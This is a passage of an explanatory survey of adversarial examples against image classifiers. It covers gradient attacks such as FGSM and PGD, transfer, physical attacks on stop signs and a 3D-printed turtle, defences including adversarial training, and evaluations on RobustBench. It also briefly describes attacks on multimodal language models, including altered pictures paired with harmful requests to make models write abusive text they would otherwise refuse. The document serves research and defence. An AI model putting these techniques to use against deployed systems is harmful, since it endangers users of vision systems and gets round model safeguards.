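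*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a compact statement of the problem they set themselves:

$$\text{minimise } \|x-x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } C(x')=l \text{ and } x'\in[0,1]^n.$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, each with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. $C(x')$ is the network's label for the altered image, and $l$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

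This is hard to solve directly. As an image gradually changes, the network's label stays the same and then suddenly jumps, which gives a search program no hint of which way to go. Szegedy's group therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the network gives $l$ a higher probability:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2+\text{loss}_l(x') \quad \text{such that } x'\in[0,1]^n.$$

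The constant $c$ sets how much weight the program gives to staying close to the original picture. If $c$ is very large, the program hardly alters the picture and the network still classifies it correctly. If $c$ is very small, the network misclassifies the picture, but the change may be easy to see. The researchers searched for the value of $c$ that gave the smallest successful change.

Photographs altered to fool networks trained on ImageNet looked the same as the originals. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) reprint one in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a picture of a dog that AlexNet labelled an ostrich. They had to exaggerate the change to make it visible.

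### The fast gradient sign method

The search was slow. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step was often enough. Their fast gradient sign method is

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

$L(x,y)$ is the loss for image $x$ with correct label $y$, and it is high when the network gives that label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

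The attacker runs the picture through the network, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient, and uses it to adjust the picture so that the loss rises, leaving the network unchanged. Training uses nearly the same calculation to lower the loss by adjusting the network's internal numbers.

Next, the attacker keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. The sign is +1 where a higher pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would. Finally, the attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the corresponding sign.

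The attack ignores the sizes because of the perturbation budget, the largest change that an attacker may make. This budget limits how far each pixel value can move, but not how many can move. Changing a pixel that matters very little therefore doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the best plan is to move every pixel as far as the budget allows. Other budgets lead to other attacks. Serban and colleagues also describe limits on the number of altered pixels and on the overall distance between the two images, the measure that Szegedy's group used.

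This method produced the panda image that GoogLeNet misclassified as a gibbon. Here $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

One early result used a larger change. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the brightness range. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

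### How 150,528 small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a program much simpler than a deep network, one that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each value by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

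The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they add

$$150{,}528\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx5.9.$$

If the attacker instead chooses each direction by tossing a coin, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. What remains after they cancel typically grows only with the square root of the number of changes:

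$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx0.015.$$

The two altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet one moves the score nearly 400 times as far as the other.

Suppose the program distinguishes cats from dogs and its score is the natural logarithm of the odds of "cat". A picture of a dog that the program labels "dog" with 95% confidence has a score of about −2.9. The aligned change adds 5.9, which raises the score to about 3.0, or 95% confidence in "cat". After the random change, the program is still about 95% confident in "dog".

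Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that changing each of $n$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. An attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger image. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so the same weights and step would move the score by just 0.03. This may partly explain why the MNIST attack used a visible change, although the comparison is rough because weights differ between programs.

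They also tested the argument on a real program of this simple kind, trained to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones. An attacker can therefore exploit a program with no hidden layers, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

Engineers build most deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Although a deep network does more than add up weighted pixels, the sum above may therefore be a good approximation for very small changes to an image. The success of one-step attacks is evidence for this, since a single straight step would work badly if the loss curved sharply nearby. Researchers have proposed several other causes of adversarial examples, and the linear argument does not rule them out.

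### Projected gradient descent

The fast method calculates the gradient only once, at the original image. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent takes the same kind of step many times, with a smaller step size $\alpha$, and calculates a new gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

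The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value and keeps every value within the normal brightness range.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The pixel can then range from 92 to 108. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel down to 106. The attacker can change each pixel's direction in this way at every step, but each step requires another gradient calculation.

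An attacker can also use either method to cause a particular wrong answer, in what researchers call a targeted attack. The attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more probable. This is harder than causing just any mistake, because only one wrong answer counts as a success.

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that one exists within the perturbation budget. A failed attack proves much less and can't by itself show that a defence works, because a longer or better search might still succeed.

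### Transfer to other networks

An attacker needs a network's internal numbers to calculate its gradient, but keeping those numbers secret is not enough to protect the network. Szegedy's group found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the secret one.

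An attacker may lose little by designing altered images to fool one network and using them against others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and averaged their answers. The averaged answers were wrong on 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve networks, and on 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one of them. But the networks shared the same design and training pictures, which makes transfer easier than it would be against an unfamiliar network.

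Different programs also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues took digits altered to fool a deep network and gave them to a much simpler linear program. When both got a digit wrong, the two programs chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers think this happens because programs learn roughly the same weights from the same task, even from different random starting points, so a change that lines up with one program's weights will largely line up with the other's.

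Akhtar and colleagues also describe "universal" perturbations. Each is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and that is likely to fool a given network when added to almost any picture.

### Confident answers about meaningless pictures

An attacker does not have to start from a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that don't look like any object but that AlexNet classified with near-certainty.

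An evolutionary algorithm produced the images. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, it stored the image that had so far received the highest confidence for that label. It repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through AlexNet. If the new image scored higher for any label than the image stored there, it replaced that image. This procedure uses the network's confidence scores but not its gradient.

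The program made images in two styles. In the first, it altered pixels independently, which produced pictures like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%. For 45 labels, however, the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. In the second style, the program used a formula to draw patterns with symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. Some of these patterns also fooled a second network with a different design.

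Many of the patterns contain some feature of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from these images and found that AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network had learned the parts of objects better than their overall shape.

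AlexNet could not answer "none of these" because it had to divide 100% of its confidence among the 1,000 labels. It could still have given each label 0.1%, so the high confidence is a fault. The experiment does not measure how often a camera would produce such a picture, because the program searched for failures.

On easier tasks, random noise fooled networks without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 such noise images. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 92.8%.

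### A stop sign and a plastic turtle

The first adversarial examples were digital image files, and many stopped fooling networks after a small rotation or change of scale. Some researchers concluded that these images posed little danger to a machine with a camera, which sees objects from changing angles and in changing light.

In 2017 two groups got around this by designing a change that works on average over many views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the problem as

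$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random view of the object, defined by angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and $T$ is the range of views. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second penalises a visible difference $d$ between the altered object and the original, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the program samples new views and adjusts the object's surface pattern to improve the average.

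The group 3D-printed a turtle in colour, with a surface pattern designed to make a standard ImageNet network classify it as a rifle, a label they had picked at random. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the network labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was correct twice. It classified an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful. The network labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

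The turtle shows that changes of angle and ordinary camera noise are not a reliable defence. But the attackers had access to the network's internal numbers, and they printed only two altered objects. In a larger computer simulation with 200 combinations of object and target label, the network gave the target label for 83.4% of views on average. Making the attack work across more kinds of view generally requires a larger change to the object's surface.

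Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs. Their program changed only the sign, because an attacker cannot repaint the scenery behind it, and used colours that a printer can reproduce. In the best-known version, the changes were black and white stickers. People can easily see the stickers, but the researchers made them look like graffiti so that drivers would ignore them.

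They tested the stickers on a network they had trained to recognise 17 common American road signs, with an accuracy of 91%. It classified the altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in still photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle. They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it and tested every tenth frame. The network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of these frames, so a majority vote over the frames would also have given the wrong answer. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, classified its version of the altered sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the still photographs, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the video frames.

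The conditions favoured the attackers. They had built the first network and adapted a public design for the second, and they knew the internal numbers of both. The car drove on a straight road at no more than 20 miles per hour. The attackers also cut the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to the network. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the first network still misclassified the sign in about 90% of cases, labelling it "Speed Limit 45" in about 70% of all cases.

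The experiment shows that a sign classifier can fail on a physical object in a real street, but it did not involve a self-driving car. A car's software must first find the sign in the scene, and another group had reported that the detectors used for this resisted physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool a detector too.

### Do the same images fool people?

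Small changes don't make people mistake pandas for gibbons, but that could be because people are immune or only because attackers have never had access to the connections of a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used transfer to test this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

Researchers altered each photograph to fool ten networks, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Before the images reached the networks, a filter blurred them away from the centre, roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

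People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones. Any visible noise might have that effect, so the researchers also tested each change upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but stopped it lining up with the photograph. People were less accurate with the aligned version than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but less clear for spiders and snakes.

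In another test, both labels on offer were wrong. A person might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the label the picture had been altered towards more often than they would by chance. The changes therefore pushed people towards a particular answer, which a simple loss of picture quality would not do.

The study shows that people share some of the networks' sensitivities when they see an image very briefly, but it is not evidence that people fall for invisible changes. The researchers altered pixel values by up to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and by up to 40 in the test where neither answer choice was correct, compared with one step in the arithmetic above. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may let feedback within the brain correct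 a first impression. They also allow that people may remain vulnerable even then, but that fooling them would take adversarial images that were not designed on these networks.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people can guess what a network will answer. They ran eight experiments online, most with 200 people each. In the first, people saw 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen's group had bred, each with two labels. One label was AlexNet's answer and the other came from a different image in the set. People picked AlexNet's answer 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

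Colour alone could explain this, since an orange-yellow blob suits "bagel" better than "pinwheel". So in the second experiment, people chose between AlexNet's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They preferred the first for 71% of the images. With all 48 labels on the screen, AlexNet's answer was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance. People also did better than chance with television static, altered digits and computer images of objects from the turtle study.

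These results weaken the claim that such images are meaningless to people. But picking a label from a list is much easier than recognising something unprompted, and the experiments do not show that anyone would spontaneously see a bagel in the blob. Some headline figures also sound stronger than they are. In the test with 48 labels, 88% of people beat chance, but chance was only about 2%, so a person could beat it and still get most of the images wrong.

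Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing that it is one. The networks in these studies could only output a label from a fixed list, so their answers could not reflect that difference.

The two psychologists doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They argue that such cases may tell us more about eyesight than recognition, since people cannot respond to a difference their eyes cannot detect. This is a good reason not to treat the panda as proof that networks and people recognise objects in wholly different ways. The network's answer is still wrong, because a change too small to see cannot turn a panda into a gibbon.

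## Can training make networks resist adversarial perturbations?

Training can make a network much harder to fool, though far from immune. The most successful method is to attack the network throughout its training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, a strong attack makes an ordinary network get every picture wrong. The best network trained to resist attacks still gets about 74% right under attack.

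### Adversarial training

Goodfellow's group proposed training on adversarial examples in 2014, using their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $S$ for the set of changes the perturbation budget allows, and $L$ for the loss on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of these worst losses. Without $\delta$, the formula describes ordinary training.

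The training program alternates between the two parts. For each image in a batch, it picks a random starting point within the budget and takes several steps of projected gradient descent. It then updates the network on the altered images, using their correct labels. Because the network keeps changing, the program has to compute a new perturbation each time it reuses an image.

This training works only if the program can find changes close to the worst possible. Mądry's group tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Their experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse change that every search missed.

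The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel's color values by up to 8 of 255 levels. When the attacker had to design the changes on a separately trained copy, accuracy was at least 64.2%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate even when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

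The attack used in training has to be strong. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to resist those attacks but not attacks with many steps. The network also has to be large, because it must give the same label to a picture and every allowed variation of it, which requires a more complicated boundary between categories. Some small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave the same answer to every picture when trained against a strong attack.

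The main practical drawback is the extra computation. Mądry's group used seven attack steps for every CIFAR-10 training picture, and each step needed its own gradient calculation. The usual number is now ten, which makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

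### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other researchers proposed defences that did not need this computationally intensive training, and many seemed to work very well. Most had a flaw called gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. Slightly larger changes, still within the allowed limit, can move pixels to the next level and fool the network. An attack that relies on the gradient will miss these changes, so the defence will get a high robustness score.

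Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims or evidence that they could withstand an attacker who knew the network's internal numbers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, staying within the limits the original papers had set for attackers.

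The table compares the accuracy under attack that some of the designers reported with what the audit found.

| Defence | Test images | Reported (%) | Audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Process the image to remove the attack (strongest versions) | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Recode each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
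| The same recoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Clean the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 47 |

Adversarial training alone remained effective. Adding the recoding made the network less resistant because the recoding weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak ones.

The designers had often tested their defences against attacks that were too weak. One group tried only a single-step attack, and another dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

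Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attack failing even when it may change the picture without limit. Other researchers began to treat defences that showed none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every kind of masking, a warning Athalye and colleagues had also given when they published it.

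### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for each defence takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Their settings are fixed, so a defence's designers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones. One of the attacks doesn't use gradients, which helps when a defence masks them.

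A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This matters because different attacks often succeed on different pictures. If two attacks each fool a network on 30% of the pictures, and both fool it on 20% of all pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 60%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, to separate real progress from inflated claims. They generally exclude defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation on each picture, because these often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also invite researchers to design special attacks against the listed networks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

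Attacks tailored to particular networks have lowered several AutoAttack scores. A defence called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That would have ranked it first, but a tailored attack reduced the score to 73.10%. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. AutoAttack is much more reliable than the tests of 2018, but its scores are still only upper limits on a network's robustness.

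These are the main results on RobustBench. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Test and budget | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry's group, 2017 method | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.62 | 59.68 |

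Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017, mostly through larger networks and far more training images. An attacker can still make the best network misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The ImageNet test allows perturbations only half as large, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. Researchers don't submit every result to it, so better networks may exist.

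A few entries come with a mathematical proof of robustness. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the proof guarantees that no change within the budget would alter the correct answer on 32.24% of the test pictures. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the pictures that the attacks failed to break. But the network classified only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly, which is too low for most uses.

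Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling other kinds of image change. In a test by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training does help on average across the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, so fog is an exception, but it would be a serious one for a car that relied on such a network.

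### The price in ordinary accuracy

Research on robust networks usually reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the network would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) calculated how much clean accuracy was lost to the defence for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench lists. This loss depends heavily on what the robust networks are compared with. The next table gives the average loss in percentage points.

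| Test and budget | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. Comparing adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of similar design is a better way to judge the effect of adversarial training than comparing them with the best ordinary networks, which also benefit from newer designs and, in many cases, enormous training sets. The comparison with similar designs is direct for every network on ImageNet but only approximate on the two CIFAR tests, where Bunzel often had to use a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one.

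A company choosing software might reasonably care more about the first column, since it could buy the best ordinary network. If attacks on its system are very rare, a robust network that makes 12 more mistakes on every 100 ordinary pictures would do more harm than good.

The averages include many older networks, and the loss of accuracy on clean pictures has since shrunk. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on clean pictures, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. The leaderboard's top network is about one point below the ordinary network on the same list. This comparison understates the loss, because the top network is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra computer-generated pictures, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too.

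Some researchers reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One combination, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the top entry's, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

### Larger networks and more pictures

If bigger networks and more data have brought most of the progress, still more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2024. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million internal numbers on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures, then fitted a formula to the results. With pictures of perfect quality, it simplifies to

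$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$L$ is the loss, which here combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. $N$ is the size of the network and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains.

The formula helped them divide their computing budget better between network size and training data. They matched the previous record with 20% less training computation, then reached 73.71% robust accuracy, which is still the highest on the CIFAR-10 list. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network had used a little over $10^{21}$ calculations.

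They then showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled this network. From the answers, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the full attacked test set, because about 10% of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. In one case, people no longer agreed that an attacked picture of a horse showed a horse, so a network that gave the same answer as they did would be marked wrong.

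A perfect score is therefore the wrong target for this test. If people score about 90%, the best network, at about 74%, is roughly 16 points behind them. The human study was small, though, and the predicted ceiling comes from extending a curve to about a billion times more computation than anyone had used. The prediction also assumes the same general training method and network design. A better method could change the curve, and Bartoldson's group recommend looking for one. They also recommend attacks that produce only images that still fit their labels.

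More training data also makes networks without adversarial training more robust, but only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after an adversarial perturbation. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. On the fitted line for data, going from the smallest training set to the largest, which has 18,000 times as many images, lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%.

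These two trends overlap, because the larger networks also tended to have more training data. Data quality mattered as well. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as much data were almost as robust.

This study defined "attack" much more broadly than RobustBench does. Most of its changes were visible, such as coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur, or a drawing in place of a photograph. The researchers did not use the networks' gradients to search for the worst change. The results therefore provide little evidence about perturbations too small to notice.

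The study also trained three networks on pictures covered with geometric patterns. They learned to handle new arrangements of the patterns but not new colours, much as Geirhos's networks had learned to handle one kind of noise but not another. Six people without such training stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength of a pattern that caused many errors in most of the networks tested alongside them.

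### Multimodal models under attack

A multimodal model usually passes a picture through an image encoder, a vision network that turns it into lists of numbers. A language model then uses these numbers to write an answer. Many open models use CLIP as the encoder. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate a gradient through the whole system and use it to alter the picture and change what the model writes.

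Such attacks defeat ordinary models almost completely. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on questions about photographs. Under attack, the ordinary version scored 0%, and a version whose image encoder had received some adversarial training scored 23%. A third version scored 61%. Its encoder was adversarially trained on web-scale data, and the model received further adversarial training as it learned to answer questions.

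Longer reasoning is not a good substitute for a robust image encoder. McDonald and colleagues recount a test in which pictures designed to fool Google's Bard also fooled o1-v, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 46% of the time. The rate fell only to 39% when o1-v reasoned at the greatest length tested. In the researchers' own experiments, extra reasoning helped much more if the image encoder was already robust. Given an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, a model with a robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The ordinary version mentioned it four times, said it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

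Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that the encoder needs adversarial training first. Adversarial training of a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder worsened its performance on both clean and attacked pictures. A model built around an encoder that had already had large-scale adversarial training was 11.7 points more accurate on questions about attacked pictures than models with earlier defences, which had kept the encoder close to the original CLIP. Adversarial training of the whole model then added another 4.3 points.

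The same models were also harder to misuse. Attackers can pair an altered picture with a harmful request to make a model write abusive text it would normally refuse. The robust models produced much less of it, although their training had not included such attacks.

The study also tested a defence that needs much less computation: randomly transforming each picture before an ordinary model sees it. This raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models. However, Malik and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the transformations. Random resizing had also looked promising on ImageNet in 2018, until the auditors took the randomness into account and reduced its accuracy to zero.

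Both studies ran their own experiments on open models, several of which are old by late-2026 standards. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so attacks on those models depend on transfer. Transferred attacks succeeded 46% of the time against o1-v, but that rate may not apply to its successors.

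## Why do accurate networks fail in these ways?

Training rewards a network for predicting labels correctly, regardless of which image features it uses. If backgrounds predict labels, the network can learn to rely on them, and it will then fail when the backgrounds change. It can also learn to rely on patterns too faint for people to see, which an attacker can fake. This explains much, but not all, of why networks fail on shifted images and on adversarial ones. Researchers still disagree about why tiny changes to an image have such large effects.

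### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Many different rules fit any set of training images. Some only memorise the images, so they fail on a test set from the same source. But a rule based on a shortcut passes that test, as did the network that responded to grass instead of dogs.

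To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

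An imperfect shortcut can still give a network high accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 98% of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. In the other 200, the backgrounds are swapped. A network that uses only the background will be right 98% of the time, both in training and on a test set from the same source.

The usual training loss for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that knows nothing gives each animal 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A network that gives 98% to whichever animal the background suggests has an average loss of

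$$-0.98\ln 0.98-0.02\ln 0.02\approx0.10.$$

The network removes about 86% of the loss by using the background, before it has learned anything about the shape of a cow. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 200 exceptions, and the network can reduce it by memorising them. On test photographs where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels stand on grass, a network that uses only the background will be right 50% of the time.

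Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why networks rely on the easy cue. Once a network has found a simple predictor, the usual loss provides little training signal to learn more, and the usual training methods also favour simple rules. The network's design matters too, since a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture and so would not have learned the rule about corners. More data often doesn't help, because a larger collection of cow photographs from the same source will still mostly show cows on grass.

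Animals also take shortcuts. The researchers describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be telling apart very similar colours.

This account fits many of the drops in accuracy on unfamiliar images. The pneumonia network did worse at a new hospital partly because it had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. The account also explains why a network can fail to recognize a cow on a beach and can label an empty green hillside as a flock of sheep.

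### Cats with elephant skin

Some shortcuts are part of the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their shape or their surface texture. They made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly in the original pictures.

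Ten people and the four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. Many other answers matched neither cue, because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The group suspected that ImageNet was the cause, since a network can do well on it without using overall shape. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70% top-5 accuracy. The group repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings to make texture useless. The same kind of network reached only 10% when trained and tested on these stylised images.

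A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures chose shape in 81% of its answers on the conflicting images. Its design was the same as before, so the preference for texture had come from the training data. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures also made fewer errors than one trained only on ordinary pictures on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. Its average corruption error was 69.3, compared with 76.7, although it had never trained on those kinds of damage.

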